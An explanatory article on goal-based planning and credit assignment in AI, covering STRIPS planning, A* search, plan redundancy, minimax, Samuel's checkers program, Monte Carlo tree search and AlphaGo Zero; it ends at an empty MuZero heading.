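# Goal-based planning and credit assignment: how agents search for a way to a goal, and why it is hard to say which actions reached it

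## What is a goal-based agent, and what is the credit assignment problem?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program or machine that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. A goal-based agent chooses its actions by predicting what each one would lead to and checking whether the result would meet a goal. A chess program can work this way, and so can a language model that fixes bugs in a codebase. When a run ends, the agent has reached its goal or missed it, usually after many actions. The credit assignment problem is to work out which of those actions were responsible for the result, since the result alone does not show this. Researchers study the problem mostly in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error, using a numerical score called the reward that measures how well it did.

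### Reacting and predicting

The simplest agents map the current sensor reading straight to an action, without predicting anything. A thermostat switches the heating on when the temperature falls below a set point. A robot vacuum cleaner might follow the rule "if the floor here is dirty, suck; otherwise move on". Such rules are fast and often good enough, but each one serves a single purpose. A delivery robot that follows the rule "turn left at the lift" reaches one office, and an engineer has to replace the rule to send it to a different one.

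A goal-based version of the same robot needs a goal (the office it should reach) and a model of the world, which is whatever the agent uses to predict the result of an action it has not taken. Here the model could be a floor map. To choose a turn, the robot tries the options on the map and picks one that leads to the office. A new destination requires only a new goal, and if a corridor closes, one correction to the map changes every route that ran through it. However, planning takes extra computation and depends on the model being accurate. If the map is wrong, the robot may plan a route through a wall.

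A goal can also specify more than a final state. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines goals as conditions on what happens over time. A goal can require a certain state to hold at the next step or eventually, and it can combine sub-goals in sequence or as alternatives. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine, step by step, or find an engineer and report the fault.

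Inside a trained system the contrast between reacting and predicting is less sharp than it looks. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so that intelligent behavior needs no internal copy of it, and many later systems did learn capable behavior without an explicit model. Richens and colleagues proved a limit to this position. They consider an agent that accepts any goal made of up to *n* sub-goals in sequence, and reaches it with a probability at least 1 − δ times the best achievable. Anyone who can set goals for such an agent can work out the environment's probabilities from its choices. The method is to pose an either-or goal whose two halves are incompatible. The agent's choice of action shows which half is likelier to succeed, and a series of these comparisons pins down the probability *P* that a given action leads to a given next state, with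 an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an event with a 50% chance and an agent that performs optimally (δ = 0), the bound is 0.1 when *n* is 51 and 0.05 when *n* is 201. So longer goals require a more accurate model. This does not apply to agents that pursue only next-step goals, since their behavior need not contain any information about these probabilities.

The original proof assumes a deterministic agent that observes its whole environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that choose at random and to environments they see only in part, although the model recovered from a random agent is worse. Both results show that a capable agent's behavior contains enough information to recover a predictive model, but not that the agent uses this model to make predictions each time it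 acts.

### The key-and-door task

In a simple example, an agent faces a task with one key, one long corridor and one locked door. At the start, it takes the key with probability 0.5. In the corridor, it flips a fair coin 100 times to choose between a left and a right tile, and none of these choices affects anything later. At the end, it tries the door with probability 0.5. The reward is 1 if the agent has the key and tries the door, and 0 if it does only one of these or neither. The key and door choices are independent, so the agent succeeds in 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of its runs.

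This is a simplified form of a standard test called Key-to-Door, which *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (2018) used along with several variants. The published versions have apples in place of the coin flips. In *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020), taking the key brings no immediate reward, each of ten apples in the middle room gives a reward at once, and the door gives a small reward at the end, so most of the total comes from the apples. The apples are a serious distraction. *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (2021) reports that IMPALA, a standard learning agent, easily learned to collect apples but failed to learn to take the key consistently. Removing the apples leaves only the delay and the hundred choices that do not matter. A corridor of 100 steps is also realistic for the test, since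 the version in *Adaptive Pairwise Weights for Temporal Credit Assignment* (2021) allows 15 steps for the key, 90 for the apples and 15 for the door.

Reinforcement learning has standard terms for the parts of such a task. The notation here is close to that of *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023).

| Term | Meaning | Notation |
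|---|---|---|
| State | Everything about the situation at one moment that matters for what can happen next | $s_t$ |
| Action | What the agent does in that state | $a_t$ |
| Goal | A condition on states, or on whole histories, that the agent has to bring about | $\tau \models g$ (run $\tau$ satisfies goal $g$) |
| Policy | The rule, possibly random, by which the agent picks an action in each state | $\pi(a \mid s)$ |
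| Trajectory | One complete run of states and actions, from start to outcome | $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_T)$ |
| Horizon | The number of steps between the start and the outcome | $T$ |
| Return | The total reward from a given step to the end, with later rewards possibly discounted | $G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T-1} \gamma^{k-t} r_k$ |
| Value | The return to expect from a state if the agent follows policy $\pi$ from there | $V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G_t \mid s_t = s]$ |
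| Action value | The return to expect after a given action in a state, if the agent follows $\pi$ afterwards | $Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G_t \mid s_t = s, a_t = a]$ |
| Advantage | How much better an action is than the policy's average in that state | $A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$ |

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step *t*, the discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is an average over all the runs the policy could produce. In the key-and-door task the horizon is 102: one choice at the key, 100 in the corridor and one at the door. Each choice has two options, so there are 2<sup>102</sup> possible trajectories, about 5 × 10<sup>30</sup>. The only reward is an outcome reward at the end, so without discounting (γ = 1) the return is the same at every step of a run. The value of the starting state is the success rate, 0.25.

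A state can include more than what an agent currently sees. Two agents at the same door, with the same view, can face different futures if only one has the key, so the state must include whether the agent has it. *Adaptive Pairwise Weights for Temporal Credit Assignment* gives the agent this information as a separate yes-or-no input. Many real agents, however, receive only a partial view of the state, so their policies have to work from the history of what they have seen and done.

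The value of a state also depends on the agent's policy. Holding the key is worth more to an agent that always tries the door than to one that rarely does.

Goals and rewards both describe what the agent should achieve. In the key-and-door task they match easily, since the reward is 1 exactly when the agent opens the door. For the general case, Pignatelli and colleagues define a goal as an ordering of possible histories from less to more preferred. They cite a theorem that, under mild conditions, some reward function agrees with that ordering, but that function still has to be written.

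### The question before acting and the question after

An agent standing next to the key can ask what would happen if it took the key. After a failed run, it can ask whether the run would have succeeded if it had taken the key. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, places these questions on different levels of a hierarchy of causal questions. The first is about an intervention and is written $P(y \mid do(x))$, the probability of outcome *y* if the agent sets its action to *x*. The second is a counterfactual and is written $P(y_x \mid x', y')$, the probability that *y* would have happened under action *x*, given that the agent in fact did *x′* and the result was *y′*.

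Researchers can answer the question about intervention by having the agent take the key in a thousand runs and leave it in another thousand, then comparing the success rates. Experiments alone cannot answer the counterfactual question, because it concerns one particular run that nobody can repeat. Pearl compares this to a drug trial, where researchers cannot go back and see how the patients they treated would have fared without the drug. Answering the counterfactual question requires a model of how the outcome comes about and an assumption about what stays fixed. Suppose the agent left the key, walked the corridor and tried the door. If its later choices had all stayed the same, taking the key would have turned this failure into a success. In a run where the agent walked away from the door, taking the key would have changed nothing. An agent still next to the key cannot tell which of these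 runs it is in, because the flip at the door has not happened yet.

*Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same point with a planet that has three suns, whose chaotic motion brings lethal heat and cold at unexpected times. A survivor who took shelter a day too late could imagine new patterns of heat and cold and test sheltering earlier in them, but differences between the imagined patterns would obscure the effect of the decision. Asking whether sheltering earlier would have helped in the conditions that actually occurred removes those differences from the comparison. It may also be easier, since it does not require predicting how three suns will move.

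Planning estimates an action's effect in advance, by predicting what it would lead to, while credit assignment estimates that effect afterwards, from what happened. A model of the world can serve both purposes, and *Forethought and Hindsight in Credit Assignment* (Chelu, Precup and van Hasselt, 2020) studies both uses together. A forward model predicts the state and reward that follow from an action. A backward model predicts which earlier states could have led to the present one, so it can be used to find the old estimates that a new result should correct.

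### Minsky's problem and Newell's doubt

*Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky's 1961 survey of the field, sketches a machine that looks ahead by combining a predictor with an evaluator. It also gives the classic statement of the credit assignment problem. The learning machines of the time worked by reinforcement, so after a success they became more likely to repeat whatever they had just done. Minsky saw that this runs into trouble on hard problems, because the machine has to divide the "credit for success of a complex strategy" among all the choices that went into it. A game of chess or checkers has a definite result, but a vast number of internal decisions lie behind each win. If the run succeeds, Minsky asked, "how can we assign credit for the success among the multitude of decisions?"

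A simple way to assign credit is to divide it equally, so that each decision in a task with a million decisions gets a millionth of it. Minsky accepted that this works in special cases where the decisions are nearly independent, but observed that machines with such independent decisions are correspondingly weak at solving problems.

Minsky pointed to a failed attempt by the researcher R. M. Friedberg, whose program tried to learn to write other programs, each 64 instructions long, for a very simple simulated computer. Whenever a random program solved the assigned problem, such as computing the AND of two bits, every instruction in it became more likely to appear again in the same position. The system learned some extremely simple problems, but it took about 1,000 times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky argued that the method went wrong by rewarding instructions one at a time, because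 credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions that do a job together.

Minsky also quoted Allen Newell, who thought it "extremely doubtful whether there is enough information in 'win, lose, or draw'", taken over a whole game, for a chess-playing machine to learn anything in the time available. A result with three possible values carries at most about 1.6 bits of information, however many moves came before it, and the reward in the key-and-door task carries at most one bit about 102 choices. Newell's remedy, with which Minsky agreed entirely, was to get more information out of each game by breaking the problem into parts. When the machine achieves a goal, it reinforces the sub-goals that served it, and each tactic it tries provides evidence about the rules that produced it.

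The doubt was partly about what the computers of the 1950s could do in the time available. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, later learned to play chess at a superhuman level using only the result of each game as feedback. It needed an enormous number of games, and it chose its moves by searching ahead and using learned estimates of the value of positions, rather than relying on the result alone.

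"Credit assignment" now refers to several problems. Pignatelli and colleagues distinguish temporal credit assignment, over the successive actions of one agent, from structural credit assignment, over the internal parameters of a neural network, and from the division of credit among several agents. They describe the temporal problem as learning, from a finite amount of experience, how much an action influences an outcome. They also point out that good performance doesn't show that an agent has solved this problem. An agent that always takes the key and always tries the door succeeds every time, whatever it does in the corridor, so its perfect record doesn't reveal that the hundred choices in between were irrelevant. Researchers broadly agree on this informal idea of credit, but they measure influence in competing ways.

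## How does search find a sequence of actions that reaches a goal?

Classical planning is the simplest setting for a goal-based agent. The agent knows which state it starts in, each action has one certain result, and nothing changes unless the agent acts. The agent can therefore work out a whole sequence of actions (a plan) before it takes any of them. Even without chance, both planning and credit assignment are hard in the worst case.

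### Describing actions

The usual format for describing actions comes from the problem solver STRIPS (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971). In the simple version that most theory uses, a state is a list of the conditions that are true, and every condition missing from the list is false. An action has preconditions, which must be true before the agent can take it, and effects, which add conditions to the list or delete them. In the key-and-door task, opening the door has the precondition "the agent has the key" and adds the condition "the door is open".

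Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, gives a small example with three blocks. At the start, block C is on block A, while A and B are on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. The agent moves one block at a time, and a block has to be clear (with nothing on top of it) before it can move or receive another block. Three of the available actions are:

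| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move C from A to the table | C is clear, C is on A | C is on the table, A is clear | C is on A |
| Move B from the table onto C | B is clear, B is on the table, C is clear | B is on C | B is on the table, C is clear |
| Move A from the table onto B | A is clear, A is on the table, B is clear | A is on B | A is on the table, B is clear |

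Describing *b* blocks in this format takes *b*² + *b* conditions and *b*³ − *b*² actions. That is 12 conditions and 18 actions for three blocks, and 110 conditions and 900 actions for ten. The number of states grows much faster. Three blocks have 13 possible arrangements, and ten have about 59 million.

### Searching forward and backward

Planning in this format means finding a path through a graph whose points are states and whose links are actions (Haslum and Jonsson, *Planning with Reduced Operator Sets*, 2000). Breadth-first search examines every state one action away from the start, then every new state two actions away, and so on until it finds one that meets the goal. In the block problem, the agent has three possible first moves: C to the table, C onto B, or B onto C. Each leads to a new state, and a second move leads to five more. None of these states meets the goal, but the agent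 can reach it in three moves by putting C on the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. No shorter plan exists, because the search has already examined every state within two moves.

Checking every sequence becomes impractical as plans get longer. An agent that chooses among 10 actions at each of 20 steps has 10<sup>20</sup> possible sequences, and a computer that checked a billion per second would take more than 3,000 years to check them all.

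However, many sequences lead to the same state, so a search can skip states it has already seen. The key-and-door task has 2<sup>102</sup> trajectories but only about 200 states, because a state consists only of the agent's position in the corridor and whether it has the key. A search with an exact model solves the task almost at once. How many repeats the search can skip depends on how the designer describes the state. If each state also recorded every earlier left or right turn, no two trajectories would lead to the same state, and the search would have to consider all 2<sup>102</sup>.

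An agent can also start from the goal and work out which action could come last. *Goal Regression* describes this as the usual way for people to plan, and traces the idea back at least to Aristotle. A suitable last action achieves part of the goal and undoes none of it. Its preconditions then become subgoals for the steps before it. In the block problem, the last action could be to move A from the table onto B. Before that move, B must be on C, A must be on the table, and both A and B must be clear. Moving B from the table onto C achieves the first of these conditions, and requires C to be clear. The only condition unmet at the start is that A is clear, and moving C to the table achieves it. This gives the same three-move plan. Moving B onto C could not have come last, because B would have to be clear while A was on top of it.

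A forward search and a backward search can run together and meet in the middle. Each search then covers 10 of the 20 steps. With 10 choices per step in each direction, the two searches examine about 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> sequences in total, which takes 20 seconds at a billion per second. However, the program needs memory to store the states from at least one side so that it can detect when the searches meet.

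### A* search

A search can also use an estimate of how far each state is from the goal. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael, in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, defined an algorithm called A* that does this. For each state *n*, it computes

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where *g* is the cost of the best path found so far from the start to *n*, and *h* is an estimate of the remaining cost, known as a heuristic. A* keeps a queue of states that it has reached but not yet examined, and always takes the one with the lowest *f*.

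A simple heuristic for the block problem counts the parts of the goal that are not yet true. It never overestimates, because moving one block achieves at most one part. The start has *f* = 0 + 2 = 2. Moving B onto C gives *f* = 1 + 1 = 2, so A* tries this first. This is a dead end, because with B on C and C on A, the only possible move takes B off again. A* then goes back to the states with *f* = 3. One of them has all three blocks on the table and leads to the goal. A* examines at most six states before it reaches the goal, while breadth-first search may have to examine nine.

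In a later correction to their paper, Hart and colleagues restated its main guarantee, that A* finds a lowest-cost path whenever any path exists, provided *h* is never higher than the true remaining cost. To see why, suppose that the lowest-cost plan costs 10 and A* is about to return one that costs 12. Some state on the lowest-cost path must still be in the queue. Its *f* is the cost of reaching it plus an estimate no higher than the true remaining cost, so it is at most 10. A* would therefore examine that state before accepting the plan that costs 12. If the heuristic could overestimate, the state might have an *f* of 15 and stay in the queue while A* returned the worse plan. When every action costs 1, the lowest-cost plan is also the shortest.

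With a better heuristic, a search examines fewer states but does more computation for each. Salerno, Fuentetaja and Seipp (2025), in *Finding Minimal Plan Reductions Using Classical Planning*, ran A* with several heuristics on 700 planning tasks. A* solved 678 tasks with almost no guidance, 688 with a simple heuristic and 689 with a far more informed one. On the tasks that all three versions solved, A* took about 1,520 seconds in total with the informed heuristic and 29 seconds with the simple one.

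Even with an almost perfect heuristic, A* still has to examine exponentially many states in several standard problems, according to a result by Helmert and Röger cited in *Eliminating Redundant Actions in Partially Ordered Plans* (Olz and Bercher, 2019). Many planners therefore accept a plan that reaches the goal but may not have the lowest cost. One method, weighted A*, multiplies *h* by a number *W* greater than 1, which favors states that seem close to the goal. If the original *h* never overestimates, the resulting plan costs at most *W* times the minimum. *Action Elimination and Plan Neighborhood Graph Search* (Nakhost and Müller, 2010) reports that LAMA, which won the 2008 planning competition, starts with a large *W* to find a plan quickly and then lowers it to find better ones. Other systems take their estimates from sampled runs or learned values.

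### How hard planning is in general

Bylander proved that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input, with no limit on time.

The proof has two parts. With *n* conditions there are at most 2<sup>*n*</sup> states, so the shortest plan has fewer than 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps, since a longer one would visit some state twice. To check whether a plan of a given length exists, a program can try every state as the midpoint and check each half in the same way, storing only one midpoint for each halving. With 100 conditions, it stores about 100 states, even if the plan is far too long to write down. For the second part, Bylander showed how to turn any computation that fits in such limited memory into a planning problem whose actions carry out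 the computation's steps. Two preconditions and two effects per action are enough. A fast method for all planning problems would therefore give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE.

So no planner can solve every STRIPS problem in polynomial time, even with an exact model, unless PSPACE problems are much easier than researchers believe. As Helmert (2009) explains in *Computational complexity of classical planning*, a planner can find a plan in time polynomial in the size of the state graph, but that graph can be exponentially larger than the problem's description.

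The result concerns the worst case, and particular problems can be easier. Block stacking is easy if the plan need not be short, because the agent can put every block on the table and then build the towers from the bottom up. But Bylander cites proofs that finding a shortest plan is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Some restrictions also make planning easier in general. If actions never delete conditions, nothing the agent achieves can come undone, and the problem drops from PSPACE-complete to NP-complete. It is still not fully known which restrictions make planning easier. Bylander left open the case of one precondition and one effect per action, and Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) report partial progress on it in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS<sup>1</sup><sub>1</sub>*.

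In practice, planners often handle problems with very long solutions. Salerno and colleagues collected plans from five planners, including a plan of 4,976 actions for an agent that has to visit every cell of a grid.

### Subgoals that interfere with each other

The original STRIPS program guided its search by means-ends analysis. The planner finds a difference between the current state and the goal, picks an action that would remove it, and makes that action's unmet preconditions into new subgoals. If it starts with the subgoal "A is on B", it picks the action of moving A onto B. That action requires A to be clear, but C is on A, so the planner first moves C to the table.

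Splitting a problem into subgoals can fail when the subgoals interact. If the planner first achieves "A is on B" by moving C to the table and A onto B, it has to take A off again before it can put B on C. If it starts with "B is on C", it can put B straight onto C, but C is still on A, so it has to take B off again before it can free A. In this problem, known as the Sussman anomaly, neither order works if the planner must complete one subgoal before starting the other and never undo what it has achieved. The three-move plan succeeds because it alternates between the subgoals. It moves C to the table as a step toward "A is on B", then puts B on C, and finally puts A on B.

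A planner that is allowed to redo its work still reaches the goal, but it wastes moves. If it first tries to put A on B, it takes five moves: C to the table, A onto B, A back to the table, B onto C, and A onto B again. If it first tries to put B on C, it takes seven. Bylander suggests that, of the tractable types of planning he identified, means-ends analysis easily solves only the one in which actions have no preconditions.

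### Planning in larger steps

People rarely plan individual movements. In *Life*, a 2013 conference talk, Stuart Russell estimated that a human life consists of 20 trillion actions, counting 640 muscles that can each act ten times a second for 100 years. Hierarchical planning makes such long sequences manageable. It starts with high-level actions, such as "go to the airport", and then replaces each one with more detailed steps, such as walking to the station and taking a train.

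This saves work only if the agent can trust the abstract plan. A problem has the downward refinement property if every high-level plan that appears to succeed has a detailed version that does succeed. The agent then never has to abandon an abstract plan it has committed to. In 1991, Bacchus and Yang called it naive to expect this property in general. In the block problem, for example, if the planner describes "get B onto C" only as an action that leaves B on C, then "get A onto B, then get B onto C" appears to reach the goal. But the agent has to take A off B before it can move B, which undoes the first step.

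Russell presented a 2007 theorem, from his work with Bhaskara Marthi and Jason Wolfe, that the property always holds if the descriptions of the high-level actions are true. A true description covers the set of states the agent could reach by choosing among the detailed versions of an action. Since the agent makes the choice, one goal state in the set is enough. Exact sets are often too complicated to write down, so the planner uses two approximations. The lower set contains only states the agent can certainly reach, and the upper set contains every state it might reach. If the lower set for a whole plan contains a goal state, some detailed version of the plan works. If the upper set contains none, the planner can discard the plan. Otherwise, it has to work out more detail. In a simulated warehouse problem with a 90-step plan, neither ordinary search nor hierarchical search without these descriptions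 finished within 10,000 seconds.

### How a plan records credit

The causal links in a symbolic plan show what each action is for. A causal link connects two actions when the first makes a condition true, the second needs that condition, and no action in between changes it. In the three-move plan, moving C to the table makes "A is clear" true, which moving A onto B requires. The other two moves each achieve one part of the goal. In the key-and-door task, taking the key makes "the agent has the key" true, which opening the door requires, while the left and right choices supply no condition that a later action needs. An agent with an exact model can therefore tell which choices matter without any trial runs.

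Some planners build plans from causal links and leave the order of actions open as long as possible. Olz and Bercher describe how such a planner handles threats, which are actions that could undo a linked condition before another action has used it. The planner must place a threat either before the link begins or after it ends. This avoids the Sussman anomaly. Moving B onto C requires B to be clear, and moving A onto B would undo that, so A must move after B. Moving C to the table requires C to be clear, and moving B onto C would undo that, so C must move before B, which leaves C, B, A as the only possible order.

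Olz and Bercher also mention software that uses chains of causal links to explain why a plan contains an action. They point out that such an explanation is of doubtful use if the agent could have left the action out. The five-move plan above has this problem. Putting A on B too early makes "A is on B" true, which the move that takes A off needs. Taking A off makes "B is clear" true, which moving B onto C needs. Both moves therefore have a chain of links to the goal, although the agent could skip both.

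### Finding the useless actions

*A Spectrum of Plan Justifications* (Fink and Yang, 1993) sets out several standards for deciding whether a plan contains useless actions. An action is backward justified if a chain of causal links connects it to the goal. This is easy to check, but clearly useless actions can meet the standard. If an agent pours hot water from a kettle into a cup and then microwaves the cup, the microwaving gets credit for the heat because it came last.

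A stricter standard is that an action is well-justified if removing it alone would break the plan. The microwave step fails this test. Credit can still be ambiguous, however. If the agent boils cold water on a stove, pours it into a cup and microwaves the cup, it could skip the stove or the microwave, but not both. The test also passes every action in the five-move block plan, even though two of the moves are wasted. The first of these puts A on B and the second takes it off, so removing the first makes the second impossible, and removing only the second leaves B covered.

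By the strictest standard, a plan is perfectly justified if no group of actions can be left out. Fink and Yang proved that finding a perfectly justified version of a given plan is NP-hard, even when the plan is a simple sequence. Testing each action alone in a 100-step plan takes 100 checks, but there are 2<sup>100</sup> possible groups. Fink and Yang also described checking whether a plan is perfectly justified as NP-complete, but *Is This Plan Necessarily Redundant?* (Bachor, Dekker and Behnke, 2025) points out that their proof shows it is coNP-complete. A shorter version that works is quick proof that a plan contains unnecessary actions, but no similarly quick proof is known that a plan contains none. Olz and Bercher found that plans with a flexible order are harder still. Deciding whether even one given action can be removed is NP-complete if the planner may add ordering constraints to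 repair the plan afterwards.

Fink and Yang proposed a fast approximate method for removing unnecessary actions from a plan, which Nakhost and Müller later rediscovered. The program removes one action, then every later action whose preconditions no longer hold, and checks whether the remaining plan still reaches the goal. If it doesn't, the program puts those actions back and tries the next one. On the five-move block plan, removing the early move of A onto B also removes the move that takes A off, which leaves the correct three moves. The method can miss some unnecessary actions, and the resulting plan can depend on the order in which it tries them.

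Deleting every loop that returns to an earlier state can also be a mistake. Salerno and colleagues give an example of a five-action plan whose first two actions cancel out. Once those two are deleted, none of the remaining three can be removed, but the best version of the original plan has only two actions, including one from the deleted loop.

Their experiments suggest that useless actions are common and that the worst case is rare. On average, the share of redundant actions ranged from about 4% in plans from the two best planners to almost 23% in plans from the worst. Only 0.7% of all actions were obviously useless, meaning that no useful later step could need their effects, so most redundant actions looked as if they served a purpose. With a limit of 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per plan, the best new method found the lowest-cost reduced version of 688 of the 700 plans. A quick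 preliminary check helped a great deal by proving that, on average, 86% of the actions in a plan had to stay.

Which actions are useless also depends on the goal. When Salerno and colleagues kept only a quarter of each task's goal conditions, the share of obviously useless actions rose from 0.7% to 41%. In *Finding Optimal Cost-Bounded Plan Reductions*, Del Toro, Fuentetaja and García-Olaya study a related case, in which a new budget is too small for the full plan. They assign a value to each goal and remove actions that serve the less valuable ones until the plan fits the budget.

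## How does an agent judge an action before taking it?

An exact planner can search until it reaches the goal, so it only has to check whether a finished plan works. Most games are too large to search this way. Minsky estimated that a complete search would involve about 10<sup>40</sup> move choices for checkers and 10<sup>120</sup> for chess. An agent in such a game has to stop looking ahead at some point and estimate how good the situation is there.

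The look-ahead machine that Minsky sketched judges actions before taking them, using two learned parts, an evaluator and a predictor. The evaluator learns which situations tend to come with a reward. It works from a description, so it can evaluate an imagined situation as well as a real one. The predictor takes a description of a situation and an action, and predicts the result. To judge an action, the machine predicts the resulting situation and then evaluates it. The two parts can make up for each other's weaknesses. Minsky estimated that a chess program that only counted pieces would be devastating if it could search 20 levels ahead, but probably not brilliant at the six levels that the largest computers of the time could manage.

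### Minimax and Samuel's checkers program

In a two-player game, the agent also has to predict what its opponent will do. Suppose a program has three possible moves, and the opponent has two replies to each. The program scores the six resulting positions from its own point of view:

| Program's move | Score after reply 1 | Score after reply 2 | Backed-up score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −5 | +9 | −5 |
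| B | +2 | +3 | +2 |
| C | −1 | +8 | −1 |

The best position in the table is worth +9, but the program can reach it only if the opponent cooperates. A sensible opponent would answer A with the reply that leads to −5. The program therefore gives each move the lowest score among its replies and picks the move with the highest result. Here that move is B, which gives the current position a backed-up score of +2. This procedure is called minimax. In a deeper tree, the program alternates between taking the lowest and highest scores all the way back to the current position.

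The program can often skip part of the tree. If it examines B first, it finds that B guarantees at least +2. When it then finds that the first reply to A leads to −5, it can drop A without examining the second reply, and the same goes for C. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, never changes the chosen move. Samuel (1967) calculated in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* that a search ten moves deep with eight choices per move would take about five minutes with pruning and an ideal move order, but more than 1,000 hours without pruning.

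The original program, which Samuel (1959) described in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, took about 30 seconds per move. It usually looked at least three moves ahead, and up to 20 if captures were pending. It scored positions with a weighted sum of the piece advantage and 16 other features. It learned the weights of those 16 by comparing, at each turn, the score it had saved for its previous position with the backed-up score from a new look-ahead. If the saved score was −1 and the new one +2, the difference of +3 suggested that the earlier score had been too low. The program then gave more weight to the features that had counted in its favor and less to those that had counted against it.

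Samuel wanted the direct score of a position to match the score at the end of the most likely line of play. He observed that if this worked perfectly, it would be equivalent to looking ahead to the end of the game. The program could also learn from every move, without waiting for a win or a loss. This idea later became a general method called temporal-difference learning.

However, a program that learns from its own estimates can drift away from the real goal. Samuel therefore set the weight for piece advantage by hand. If he had reversed its sign, the program would have learned to play better and better "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose pieces. After 8 to 10 hours of machine play, the program could play better than Samuel, but it never caught up with the best humans. In 1965 the world champion won all four games against it by mail, although Samuel reports that the program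 drew one hurried game over the board.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Minimax needs a good way to score unfinished games, and for Go, programmers struggled to write one. Monte Carlo tree search can do without it. The program plays out many imagined games from the current position and keeps an average result for each move. It uses the averages to decide which moves to try next, so it explores promising parts of the tree more deeply. The most widely used version is UCT, from Kocsis and Szepesvári (2006), in *Bandit Based Monte-Carlo Planning*. Each simulation has four steps:

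1. Select: starting from the current state, follow the action with the highest UCT score at each state already in the tree.
2. Expand: on reaching a state that is not yet in the tree, add it.
3. Evaluate: estimate the value of the new state, for example by choosing random actions until the end and recording the outcome.
4. Back up: include this result in the average of every state on the path.

The UCT score of an action *a* is

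$$\bar{Q}(a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_a}}$$

where $\bar{Q}(a)$ is the average result of the simulations that took the action, $n_a$ is the number of those simulations, *N* is the number that have passed through the current state, and *c* is a constant. The first term favors actions that have done well so far. The second is larger for actions that the program has rarely tried, and a larger *c* means more exploration.

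Suppose an agent stands next to the key in the key-and-door task and has an exact model. It chooses at random in its rollouts, so it tries the door half of the time. With *c* = 1, the first six simulations might go like this:

| Simulation | UCT score of taking the key | UCT score of leaving it | Action | Result | Average after taking | Average after leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | untried | untried | take | 0 | 0 | none |
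| 2 | 0 | untried | leave | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.83 | take (tie) | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.05 | take | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.01 | 1.18 | leave | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.07 | 0.90 | take | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |

In the fifth simulation, the agent tries leaving the key again, despite the lower average, because it has tried that action only once. After six simulations, taking the key averages 0.5 over four attempts, and leaving it averages 0 over two.

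The backup step assigns credit along imagined trajectories. It credits every state on the path with the full result, whether or not that state mattered. In the third simulation the agent also stepped on the left tile at the start of the corridor, and in the fourth it stepped on the right one. In the sixth it went left again because left had the better average. The left tile then had two successes in two attempts and the right tile had one failure in one, although the choice of tile made no difference to the outcome. More simulations would even out the averages. An agent with a model can run them easily and from exactly the same state, which it can rarely do in the real world.

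Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that UCT finds the best action if it runs for long enough. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) cites a worst case in which the time needed grows faster than exponentially with the depth of the tree.

### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

AlphaGo, from Google DeepMind, combined this kind of search with neural networks and beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go in 2016. It had first learned from human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and learned only from games against itself, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*.

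For any position, AlphaGo Zero's single network gave a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. The search used the probabilities to decide which moves to explore first, and it used the estimate in place of the random playout. After 1,600 simulations, the program chose its move according to how often the search had visited each one.

These visit counts also served as training data. Suppose the network gave a move a probability of 10%, but the search spent 800 of its 1,600 simulations on that move because it led to good positions. Training then pushed the network's probability for the move toward 50%. It also pushed the value estimate for every position in the game toward the final result. The better network made the next search stronger, which produced better training data, and the cycle repeated. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against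 the version that had defeated Lee.

Silver and colleagues also measured how much the search contributed during play, using a larger network trained for 40 days. They reported the results as Elo ratings, on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
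| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

Five seconds of search per move thus added 2,130 Elo points. By the standard Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Yet even without look-ahead, the network was nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which did search. This comparison doesn't include how much search helped during training, when the network learned from millions of searched positions.

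*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) extended the method to other board games under the name AlphaZero.

### MuZero

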